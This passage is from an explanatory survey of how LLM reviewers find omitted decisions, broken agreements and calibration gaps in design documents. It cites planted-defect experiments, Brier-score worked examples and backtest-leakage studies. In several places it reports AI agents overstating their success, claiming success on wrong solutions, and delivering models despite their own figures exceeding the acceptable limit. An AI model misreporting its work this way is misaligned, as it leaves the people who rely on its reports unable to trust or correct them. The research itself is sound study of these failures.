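A goldfish can show whether a newcomer would understand the design, but not whether the design matches what people agreed to. A clearly written five-minute timeout passes that test even if the agreed value was 60 seconds. Other tools have the same limitation. Farrag examined the documentation of eight tools and found a review step in seven. Four of the seven prescribe a fresh context for the reviewer, and only two explicitly list the original requirements among the reviewer's inputs.

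### What the drafting conversation adds

In each of Farrag's 47 design documents, an AI agent removed three decisions, broke three agreements and added three visible errors. A separate session then wrote a drafting conversation of about 2,000 words for each document. The conversation mentioned each removed decision and each broken agreement once, among seven or eight other agreements that the document followed.

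The study mainly compared two reviewers, both fresh sessions of the same Claude Opus model with the same instructions. One received only the document, while the other also received the conversation, presented as its own earlier exchange. Each reviewed every document three times, which gave it 423 chances to find each kind of defect. The study also included a reviewer with a more general request and two versions of Google's five-stage review.

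| Reviewer | Visible errors found | Omitted decisions found | Broken agreements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, document and conversation | 87.5% | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| One reviewer, document only | 88.4% | 62.4% | 0.2% |
| One reviewer, document only, general request | 84.4% | 62.9% | 0.2% |
| Five-stage review with Claude Opus, document only | 79.4% | 53.9% | 1.4% |
| Five-stage review with MiMo, document only | 83.0% | 54.6% | 4.3% |

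The reviewer with the conversation found many more omitted decisions than the one without it. After correction for matching errors, the gain was 32.6 percentage points (98.33% interval 23.6 to 41.4), or about one more omission per document. The reviewer with the conversation did better on 36 of the 47 documents, equally well on ten and worse on one.

The document-only reviewer still found 62.4% of the omitted decisions, because Farrag's planting agent removed the decision but left the affected component in place. If a design requires logging but doesn't mention tests, an attentive reader may ask about tests. Removing other decisions left no such clue, and the reviewer missed some of them in all three runs.

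The 0.2% for broken agreements follows from how Farrag selected those defects. Before the experiment, he ran document-only reviewers on the candidate defects and rejected every conflict that any of them flagged. Three of these trial runs used the same procedure as the document-only reviewer in the table. The single detection in 423 chances therefore confirms that the selection worked, but it does not estimate how often a document-only reviewer would notice broken agreements in ordinary designs, where a changed value may clash with something elsewhere in the text. Farrag did not filter the omitted decisions this way, so the 62.4% does measure what the reviewer could infer.

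The 98.3% figure is relevant to reviewers because it shows that a model that can read the agreed value nearly always notices the conflict. Seeing the original request did not consistently help Song's reviewers, but he had not planted flaws of this kind.

Reading the conversation also made almost no difference to how many visible errors the reviewer found. The two reviewers' rates differed by less than a point, and the data rule out a difference of more than about 4.5 points. A reviewer can therefore work in a fresh session and still read the conversation, at least when it is as orderly as these scripts. The experiment did not test whether a builder's own arguments for a bad choice would persuade the reviewer to accept it.

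Real conversations are also longer and messier. For 15 documents, Farrag expanded the conversation to about 10,000 words while keeping the same decisions. The reviewer still found 92% of the omitted decisions and 99% of the broken agreements. But every decision was stated explicitly and stayed in force. People often reverse a decision an hour later, or settle it in a tool's output, and a reviewer could then enforce a requirement that no longer applies. Farrag suggests, but did not test, that a short record of decisions might work as well as the full conversation if somebody keeps it accurate.

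Most of the reviewers came from the same family of models that prepared the materials, which may have made the planted defects easier for them to recognise. This overlap is less likely to explain the gap between the two main reviewers, since they were the same model reading the same documents.

### Five stages against one review

The five-stage review took about five times as long as one fresh reviewer and found no more defects. Its geometric mean time was 9.03 minutes per document, against 1.81 for the single reviewer. With only the document to read, the five-stage review found 44.9% of all planted defects and the single reviewer found 50.4%.

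The evidence that the longer, five-stage review was worse than the single reviewer is less clear. The corrected difference was 7.8 points in favour of the single reviewer (95% interval 3.3 to 12.5). Under an earlier version of the judging instructions, it was 3.9 points, with an interval that included zero. The result also varied between batches, with the five-stage review slightly ahead on the first 12 documents and 11.1 points behind on the other 35. The five-stage review had no overall advantage under either judging method.

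The single reviewer's instructions listed the kinds of defect to look for, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Farrag therefore ran the reviewer again with only a general request. It found nearly as many defects as before and still did at least as well as the five-stage review, although he ran these reviews about a week later on a newer version of the software.

Merging the stage reports may explain part of the shortfall, because it may have removed some defects before the developer saw the report. When Farrag counted findings from the individual stages as well as the final report, recall rose from 44.9% to 52.0%. But the longer list also gave the judges more chances to make accidental matches, and credits for sham defects rose from 11 to 24 out of 282.

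Three runs of the single reviewer found more defects in less time than the five-stage review. Together they found 54.4% of the defects in an average of 5.79 minutes, compared with 9.42 minutes for the five-stage review on the same measure. But the developer would have had about 69 findings to read before removing duplicates, compared with about 21 in the merged report. The three runs found 51 defects that the five-stage review missed, while the five-stage review found 11 that all three runs missed, nine of which were omitted decisions.

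A version of the plugin that ran the MiMo model in different software found 47.3% of the defects but typically took almost an hour per document. The model, the software and the way it started its agents all changed, so it is unclear which caused the delay.

These results cover one release of Google's plugin, run without access to code, a reading list or a person to resolve the findings. They also don't measure everything the method is meant to do. In one design that Farrag traced through the plugin, the comprehension reader asked where to find a table of supported tools, and the question became a task for the developer in the final report. That task could help whoever implements the design, but it earned no credit because it matched no planted defect.

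Each reviewer found fewer than half of Farrag's 11 natural defects. The document-only reviewer found four, and the same reviewer found three when it was also given a conversation. The Claude version of the five-stage review found three, and the MiMo version found five. These results don't show the value of a real conversation, because a model wrote the conversations from the flawed documents and they contained no further evidence. The numbers are also too small to rank the reviewers.

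### Contradictions in tables and long documents

Visible errors are the easiest gaps to find, but only if the model can understand the document's layout. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) studied this at Fujitsu, where 41 of the 47 standard architectural design documents use tables.

The team worked with experienced project managers to identify 11 things a design review should check. They sorted these by whether a junior engineer could do the check and whether it needed more than one document. Searching for ambiguous wording requires only one document and little expertise. Checking traceability means comparing several documents to make sure nothing in an earlier one is missing from a later one. Checking feasibility requires an experienced engineer. The team judged that general-purpose models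 could handle only the checks a junior engineer could do.

The experiment covered one of these, consistency between two related documents. The researchers planted two inconsistencies in each of five document pairs, such as changing the process name "execute" to "execution" in one document, and ran each pair ten times. When the models received the tables as comma-separated text, GPT-3.5 Turbo found 25% of the inconsistencies, GPT-4 found 33% and GPT-4o found 53%. When the models first converted the tables to a format with explicit headings, they found 87%, 96% and 96%. Precision was above 90% in both conditions, so poor formatting mainly made the models miss inconsistencies rather than report false ones.

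Longer documents also made the task harder. GPT-4o found 89% of the inconsistencies in documents of 4,000 to 5,000 Japanese characters, 47% in documents of 5,000 to 6,000, and 33% in longer ones. In some cases the conversion had dropped the relevant information, and in others the information was still there but the model did not report the conflict. Fukuda and colleagues note that in a trial with automotive companies nearly 70% of design documents were longer than 5,000 characters.

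These models are old, and the exact limit is unlikely to hold for current ones. Farrag's newer reviewer found most of the visible errors in documents of at least 100 lines. The effect of the layout is still worth checking, since asking a reviewer to restate a table before judging it takes little effort.

The Fujitsu test also shows that the kind of gap a reviewer can find depends on which documents it receives. A reviewer can see that the process names conflict only if it has both documents, because the name in the later one looks fine on its own.

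### Why different studies find so many or so few omissions

In Song's experiment, described in the previous section, each text contained five planted errors, each of a different type. The strongest reviewer, GPT-5.4 with the original request, found factual errors most often and missing functionality least often.

| Type of planted error | GPT-5.4, with request | Claude Opus 4.6 (builder), fresh session without request | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with request |
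|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 58% | 48% | 35% |
| Inconsistency | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Missing handling of context | 26% | 13% | 9% |
| Missing functionality | 21% | 19% | 17% |

GPT-5.4, the stronger model, found factual errors much more often than Flash did (58% against 35%), but it led by only four percentage points on missing functionality. Each error type has only 30 planted errors, and Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

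Farrag's document-only reviewer did far better, finding 88.4% of visible errors and 62.4% of omitted decisions. In both studies, omissions were harder to find than errors in the text, but the detection rates are so different that they need explaining.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two researchers matched findings to planted defects. Song's program relied on line numbers and keywords. A missing function has no line of its own, so a reviewer can reasonably attach the finding to any of several places. If the reviewer also describes the defect in different words, the program may not count the finding. Farrag used model judges to compare meanings. He had tried text matching in a pilot and found that its errors varied from one reviewer to another.

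The planted omissions also differed. Farrag removed a decision about a component but left the component in the design, while Song's missing functionality did not necessarily leave such a trace. Farrag's reviewer wrote about five times as many findings per document as the builder's model did in Song's fresh sessions, so it had many more chances to name the right flaw. The studies also used different models and kinds of text.

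Farrag's instructions named the kinds of defect to look for, but that does not explain the difference, since his reviewer found just as many omitted decisions with the general request. Neither 21% nor 62% is the rate at which models find missing parts in general. The rate depends on what is missing and on what clues to it remain in the document.

### Why absences are hard to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple case of finding missing parts. It gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to program code. A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

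The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. No model exceeded 40.0% on code changes. The researchers then tested three of the models on texts with foreign lines inserted instead of real lines removed. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. On missing lines, they had scored between 30.2% and 73.5% on poems and between 29.0% and 35.7% on code changes.

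Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its input as it processes each part. A missing line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no position in the input for the model to attend to. To test the idea, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. The average F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2% to 62.1%.

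The improvement fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker also tells the model how many lines are missing and where, which would make the task easier for any reader. The experiment had no error bars, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are little evidence of what a current model can do. The task is also easier than design review in one respect, because a design reviewer rarely has a complete version to compare against.

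Models did poorly on AbsenceBench, but Farrag's reviewer found 94.8% of omitted decisions when it had the conversation. His reviewer was a newer model, and it had a different task. It could check the design for each of about 14 explicit agreements in the conversation, while the models in AbsenceBench had to keep track of up to a thousand lines of verse. A short list of things that should be present may therefore make an absence noticeable.

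### How a list of facts restores detection

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on medical notes. AI tools write such notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model often checks them against the transcript. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate notes. In 293 they removed a fact that the transcript established, such as an allergy, and in 202 others they added or altered something.

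They built eight versions of a checking model, which differed in whether the model had to check for completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the checker scored the flawed note below the accurate one, with ties counting as half. A checker that guessed would get 0.50.

The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The result was even less useful in practice, since a real checker sees one note without an accurate copy beside it. The two yes-or-no versions that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the accurate notes. Asking explicitly about missing information improved the main measure by only about 0.05. Repeated voting and automatic rewriting of the instructions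 did not produce a usable checker either.

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones. One model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then rated how serious it would be to omit each fact, and a checker decided whether the note included it. The system flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the accurate ones.

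A single prompt, which told one model to make the list and then check it, caught more (36.9%) and raised false alarms on 6.2% of accurate notes. It needed a large allowance for reasoning but cost about $0.05 per note, a tenth as much as the multi-step system. Its only flag was a score below ten, so a person would have to search for the problem, whereas the multi-step system named the missing fact.

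Judging each fact separately improved the detection of omissions more than supplying a list of facts did. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary checker the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. A system that gave a separate verdict on every fact in a similar list reached 0.79. The way the system combined those verdicts also mattered. One missing fact among about 38 changes the average by less than three points, so an average barely separates flawed notes from accurate ones. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

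With more reasoning, an ordinary checker's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but the extra reasoning did not replace the separate checks. The multi-step system's overall score was a poor indicator of added or altered statements (0.66), because a false statement does not remove any listed fact. A team that uses a list to find omissions still needs an ordinary review for errors in the text.

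Performance changed a good deal on 261 notes from commercial products. The multi-step system flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. Real notes leave out many things, so a checker that works on carefully completed notes may give users too many warnings on real ones. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it caught 32.2% of the known omissions and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the other notes.

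Most of these results come from one family of checking models. A Gemini model did somewhat better on single notes but showed the same difference between omissions and other errors. A physician who helped write the paper did the clinical checks on the benchmark.

The method should also work for a design review that has access to the record, although neither Fox nor Farrag tested it there. One model would list the decisions made in the conversation, and the reviewer would look for each of them in the design. If nobody discussed a subject, the list has to come from general knowledge of what such a system needs. For the delivery service, it might include specific questions such as "Where does the service store the actual arrival date?" and "What happens if the feed is a week old?" If the model writing the list shares the builder's blind spots, the list may omit the same things as the design.

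Even a good list fails when a fact is missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere. In 57 of the flawed medical notes, the researchers had removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention, nearly always under a different heading. The multi-step system flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four. A design can have the same fault. Its introduction might say that the service will compare forecasts with actual deliveries, while no component records the deliveries. A reviewer that checks only whether the subject appears will find it in the introduction and miss the gap. Fox and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, checking each section separately. For a design, that would mean asking which component performs each function.

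## Calibration gaps

The delivery service estimates the probability that a delivery will be late, but its design includes no record of which deliveries were late. The service is miscalibrated if, say, it gives a set of deliveries an 80% chance of being late and only 60% of them are. It has a separate flaw, a tracking gap, if nobody compares those two percentages, because then nobody can tell whether its probabilities are accurate.

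A reviewer can find a tracking gap by reading the design and noticing that nothing stores the arrival dates, which are needed to check the forecasts. The design may also give it reasons to suspect miscalibration, such as an implausibly narrow range of arrival times. But the reviewer needs outcomes to tell whether the probabilities are wrong, by how much and in which direction.

Calibration also differs from accuracy. If 40% of deliveries are late, a service that predicts a 40% chance of lateness for every delivery is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help decide which deliveries need backup stock.

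### Measuring calibration

Suppose the service has made 100 forecasts and somebody has recorded the outcomes.

| Stated probability of lateness | Forecasts | Late deliveries | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The forecasts of 0.2 are well calibrated, but the forecasts of 0.8 are too high. If we treat 0.8 as "late" and 0.2 as "on time", the service predicts 30 + 40 = 70 deliveries correctly, an accuracy of 70%. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 would correct the calibration and leave the accuracy at 70%.

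The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a late delivery and 0 for one on time:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the delivery is late and 0.64 if it is on time, so the errors for the 50 forecasts of 0.8 add up to 30 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64 = 14. The errors for the 50 forecasts of 0.2 add up to 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04 = 8. The total is 22 for 100 forecasts, which gives a Brier score of 0.22. Lower is better, and forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

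Murphy showed in 1973 that the score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share. Despite its name, it measures an error, so lower is better. Here it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02.
- Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate risky deliveries from safe ones. It is the average squared gap between each group's observed share and the overall share of 40%: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.04.
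- Uncertainty depends only on how often deliveries are late: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24.

Together they give 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Always stating 0.4 would score 0.24, with no reliability error and no resolution. The miscalibrated service does slightly better because it separates the deliveries. If its 0.8s were corrected to 0.6, it would score 0.20.

A Brier score means little without a baseline on the same cases, since some events are easier to forecast than others. Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives the example of 0.086 for a group of highly accurate human forecasters and 0.103 for the best language models, a gap that few readers could call large or small. In *Agents that improve without retraining*, Vyborov (2026) reports a score of 0.194 for his seven forecasting agents, compared with 0.217 for a baseline that used only the frequency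 of each kind of event, known in hindsight. Both figures come from the system's developer, but the comparison is the right one to make.

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into ranges and averages the absolute gap between stated and observed values, weighted by the number of forecasts in each range. Here it is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.10. It doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Comparing the average forecast with the overall rate of late deliveries does show this, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If 20 of the 0.2 forecasts had ended in late deliveries instead of 10, half of all deliveries would have been late, matching the average forecast of 0.5, but the expected calibration error would have been 0.20.

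How much the error matters depends on how the system uses the predicted probability. The service orders backup stock when the probability is above 0.3, so correcting it from 0.8 to 0.6 would change none of its orders. If the threshold were 0.7, the same correction would cancel all 50.

#### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose the service had made only ten forecasts of 0.8, and six of the deliveries were late. The observed share would again be 60%, but a perfectly calibrated service would do this badly or worse fairly often. The probability of six or fewer late deliveries out of ten, when each has an 80% chance, is

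Σ (k = 0 to 6) C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10 − k) ≈ 0.12

The same calculation for 30 or fewer out of 50 gives about 0.001, so the larger sample is strong evidence of miscalibration. Both calculations assume the deliveries are independent. If one port strike accounts for 20 of the 50 outcomes, those 20 deliveries provide little more information than a single delivery.

A very large calibration error shows up even in a small sample. The Signal's *Worse Than Random* (2026), a post in the voice of an AI agent that forecasts weather for betting markets, describes 17 forecasts with an average probability of 2.4%. Ten of the events happened. Even if several depended on the same weather, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The system's overall Brier score was 0.365, while stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25 (lower is better).

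### Why stated confidence needs checking

A builder might have the delivery service use a language model, instead of a statistical method, to estimate how likely each delay is. These estimates are often too high or too low. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) followed a preregistered analysis plan and asked 11 models to state their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

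The average hides errors in both directions. Most models were overconfident about hard logic puzzles and underconfident about easier science and reading questions, so telling a model to be less confident across the board would make its stated confidence more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then stated the probability that the guess was close enough. Actuarial tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%.

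On the same test, the five models sold as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. All 11 models are now old, so these figures may not hold for current ones. Model size may matter too. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A builder who chooses a small model to save money could get a service that gives almost every delivery the same probability.

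#### Confidence in finished work

Builders are also overconfident about whether their own systems work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared coding agents' estimates of their chance of success with their results. GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. All three overestimated their success, whether they estimated it before the work, after it, or in an adversarial review of the finished code.

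*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason. Its agent worked in business software and almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. The software raised an error if the agent used a wrong field name, but not if it made a poor business decision. A delivery service with bad probabilities also runs without raising an error.

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models by presenting the same answers both as the model's own reply and as part of the user's message. When asked for a percentage, the models gave their "own" answers 18 points more confidence on average, ranging from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen model. Presenting the answer as the user's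 also improved calibration. Asking for a confidence estimate in a fresh session, with the work presented as outside material, should help for the same reason, although the experiment used multiple-choice questions, not finished systems.

A reviewer's confidence in its findings needs the same caution. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had models audit 96 synthetic backtests (trials of a trading strategy on past data). Half contained a planted flaw, and the other half were clean versions of the same backtests. When the models judged a clean backtest with more than 85% stated confidence, they wrongly flagged it 35% of the time.

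*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) had models choose the sounder of two experiment designs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, so its stated confidence could not help a reader decide which answers to check. Several other models were less confident when the sounder design came second, even on pairs where they chose it in both orders.

Statistical correction can make stated probabilities more useful. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that uses it to correct for language models' biases. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of recent analyses, also recommends adjusting a model's forecasts afterwards and capping extreme values. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a learned correction can work better than training the model specifically to forecast. But a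 team can't work out its own correction, such as lowering 0.8 to 0.6, unless it tracks how past probabilities compared with outcomes.

### What calibration tracking requires

Storing the actual arrival dates would close only part of the gap in the delivery design. A useful comparison needs six things, and a reviewer can ask about each.

| Requirement | Question for the reviewer to ask |
|---|---|
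| Logged probabilities | Where does the service store the probability it acted on, with the time and model version, and can a later forecast overwrite it? |
| A rule for deciding outcomes | Which date and which record determine whether a delivery was late, and what happens to cancelled orders? |
| Enough cases in each range | How many completed deliveries will there be at around 0.8 before anyone draws a conclusion? |
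| Data not used for tuning | Which deliveries has nobody used to choose or adjust the model? |
| Checks for drift | Who compares recent results with older ones, how often, and what happens if they differ? |
| A record of the system's own effects | How does the log mark deliveries that changed because somebody acted on the forecast? |

#### Recording forecasts and outcomes

Lateness usually gets easier to forecast as the delivery date approaches. Suppose the service gives a 0.2 probability of lateness when it decides not to order backup stock, then 0.9 the day before delivery because the truck has broken down. The 0.2 forecast is the one to score. If the delivery is late, the squared error of that forecast is 0.64, compared with 0.01 for the later one.

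World Monitor, a service that publishes AI forecasts of world events, had a rule against this substitution. Habib (2026), in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, described a log that permanently kept each original probability, and he published scores for 32 forecasts in July 2026. He withdrew the scores in October after an audit found that the system sometimes scored a later probability instead of the original, counted some forecasts more than once, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them. Habib doesn't name the auditor. A reviewer who read only the July description would have had no reason to object, because the flaws were in the implementation. Finding them requires the scoring code and a sample of the records.

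The rule for outcomes can also fail when a forecast's criteria are too vague to judge. By Habib's July count, 92 of 124 closed forecasts were void for this reason. His later withdrawal makes the exact figure doubtful, but vague criteria are a common risk when a model writes its own questions. The delivery service would have the same problem if nobody defined "late".

The Signal's weather system made errors because it calculated with exact temperatures, while the market paid out on whole degrees. Suppose the forecast was 11.6°C with a standard deviation of 0.8°C. The probability of at least 12°C is then about 31%. If the official figure is rounded to the nearest degree, anything from 11.5°C up counts as at least 12°C, and the probability becomes about 55%. The system also treated agreement among four weather models as a sign of certainty, although the models were similar enough to share the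 same errors.

#### Testing on enough fresh cases

Some systems have the tools to track calibration but too few outcomes to measure it. Calibration Ledger's *Track record* (2026), a small public log, locks each probability when it posts a forecast and automatically calculates the three parts of the Brier score. It listed nine forecasts and no outcomes. Its calibration curve appears after ten outcomes, which is too few to reveal anything but a very large error, especially if the forecasts are spread across several probability ranges.

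The cases must also be new to the people and models that built the system. If the team uses the 100 deliveries to correct 0.8 to 0.6, the corrected service will look perfectly calibrated on those deliveries, even if the correction fails on the next 100. The Signal's Brier score on past data improved from 0.45 to 0.23 after recalibration, but according to the post, this gain calls for caution because the sample was small and the fit used the same kind of data.

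Test data can lose its independence through a simple overlap in dates, as happened with a trading system called FactorForge. *The Friday Night Audit That Changed How I Trust My AI Trading System* (2026) reports that the developer had reserved the period from July 2024 to January 2025 for a final test. But the routine tests for comparing strategies used data up to the end of 2025 and overlapped with that period. A strategy could reach the final test because it had already done well on part of the same data.

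#### Acting on the results

A long-run average can hide a recent change. Suppose the service forecast a 0.8 chance of lateness for 50 deliveries, and 20 of the first 25 were late but only 10 of the next 25. The total is still 30 of 50, or 0.6. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated for the first 25 deliveries and twice as high as they should have been for the next 25, so correcting them all to 0.6 would be wrong for both periods.

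Someone also has to act when the reported errors are too large. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) examined agents that fitted models of physical systems to measurements (the paper calls this "calibration", in a different sense of the word). In 39 unsuccessful runs, the agents reported the error for every experiment they had fitted, and in 38 of those they delivered the model even though their own figures exceeded the acceptable limit.

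Giving a forecaster its calibration results does not guarantee that it will improve. Vyborov compared the performance of five agents before and after calibration feedback, and three improved. The other two lowered their confidence after he had told them to raise it. A reviewer should therefore look for a rule that takes effect when calibration is poor, such as one that stops the service from placing orders automatically when calibration error exceeds a set limit.

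The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose that 40 of the 50 deliveries with a forecast of 0.8 would have been late, but the purchasing manager saw the warnings and called the suppliers, and ten of those 40 then arrived on time. The log would show 30 late deliveries out of 50. The forecasts were correct when the service made them, but a team that doesn't know about the calls would lower them to 0.6. The manager might then call fewer suppliers, and more deliveries might be late.

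Ordering backup stock doesn't itself affect whether the supplier delivers on time, so the original deliveries need no special treatment unless someone also cancels or changes them. If people do intervene, the team can record each intervention and examine those cases separately. To estimate what would have happened without the intervention, the team would need comparable deliveries on which nobody acted, and leaving risky deliveries alone to get that data may cost too much.

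### Backtests as a shortcut

Waiting for outcomes takes time, so builders often backtest a forecaster by running it on past events. For the delivery service, that would mean forecasting last year's deliveries with only the information available before each one. A backtest can provide hundreds of outcomes in a day, but they are useful only if the forecaster has no access to later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways that such information can leak in.

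The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. For example, a question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions with settled answers can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing test set and at least 10% in another required no real forecasting. A backtest on completed deliveries has a similar problem if it leaves out orders that never arrived, because these include the worst delays.

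#### Leaks through search

Backtesting a forecaster that reads the news requires old news, but search engines' date filters don't reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the filters on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, searching for pages from before each question opened. On Google, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one directly revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%.

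Some old pages had later updates. Others were unchanged but had links to recent articles beside the text. One 2016 article appeared next to a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023, and the snippet answered the question.

The researchers then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025 using different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. Every question had at least one page that gave away the answer, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of questions. The same model both judged which pages leaked and made the forecasts, though its leak ratings agreed with human ratings 76% of the time on a sample.

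#### Leaks through training data

A model's training data may also include the outcomes. Developers publish a cutoff date after which the data supposedly contains nothing, but Paleka and colleagues treat these dates as rough guides. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave them the date of a November 2023 meeting, although its stated cutoff was October 2023. This may have been a guess, since people were already discussing the meeting publicly in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

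Even a small leak can improve the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out the effect for a forecast that moves part of the way towards the true outcome. If w is the share of the distance it moves, the remaining error is 1 − w times the original one. The Brier score squares the error, so the improvement as a share of the original score is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

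An honest forecast of 0.2 for a delivery that turns out late has a squared error of 0.64. If a vague memory of a port strike moves the forecast halfway to 1 (w = 0.5), the forecast becomes 0.6 and the squared error falls to 0.16. This partial leak produces three quarters of the gain that knowing the outcome would.

A common check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff and takes a sharp fall as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only events settled after each model's cutoff, which the model could not have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Models have more information about the period close to their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for later events even when nothing has leaked.

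An even record before and after the cutoff can also hide leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes. If a design includes only a before-and-after comparison, the reviewer should ask for one of these checks.

#### Copying someone else's forecast

A backtest with no leaks may still give the builder too much credit. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where a model may be able to look up what people expect and repeat it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench, a public comparison of forecasters that supplies the current price on market questions. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them scored worse than the price they were given. None reliably beat the price once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.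 For the delivery service, the equivalent baseline might be the carrier's estimated arrival date. If the service can't beat that estimate, its probabilities add little, even if they are well calibrated.

A backtest also can't show how people will respond to the forecasts, because nobody saw them at the time. Live tracking is therefore still necessary after a good backtest.

### Whether reviewers notice missing tracking

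A reviewing model should arguably catch a tracking gap. Any system that acts on probabilities needs to compare them with outcomes, and methods for doing so have been standard for decades, so a capable model should be able to apply them. It can also check the design for this comparison without waiting for outcomes or accessing the running system.

Missing tracking is an omission, and models find omissions less often than errors in the text. A tracking gap may also be the only thing missing from a design, and Fu and colleagues found that models had more trouble when fewer lines were missing. Fox and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which a reviewer could examine only the possible problems it could name. They also cite a study in which physicians noticed omissions about as often as factual errors, so a human reader may be a useful check on a model.

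A checklist partly addresses the objection because it gives the reviewer a specific question to answer, such as where the service stores the actual arrival date, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of calibration without prompting.

Ulesov and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Their main reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 35 of 48 planted flaws in backtest code when given an open request, and all 48 when given a list of the eight possible kinds of flaw. The largest gain was on code that prepared past data with statistics from the whole period, including the future. The reviewer found one of six such flaws without the list and all six with it.

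The list also reduced false alarms from 45 of the 48 clean programs to 10, and adding a note that clean programs were common reduced them to none. GPT-4o mini still flagged 38 clean programs with the same list and note, so a checklist doesn't make up for a poor reviewer. The researchers had planted these flaws by changing existing code, and the list named exactly the kinds they planted. Finding a missing component could be harder. On medical notes, where the task was to find missing facts, checking a list helped but still left most omissions undetected.

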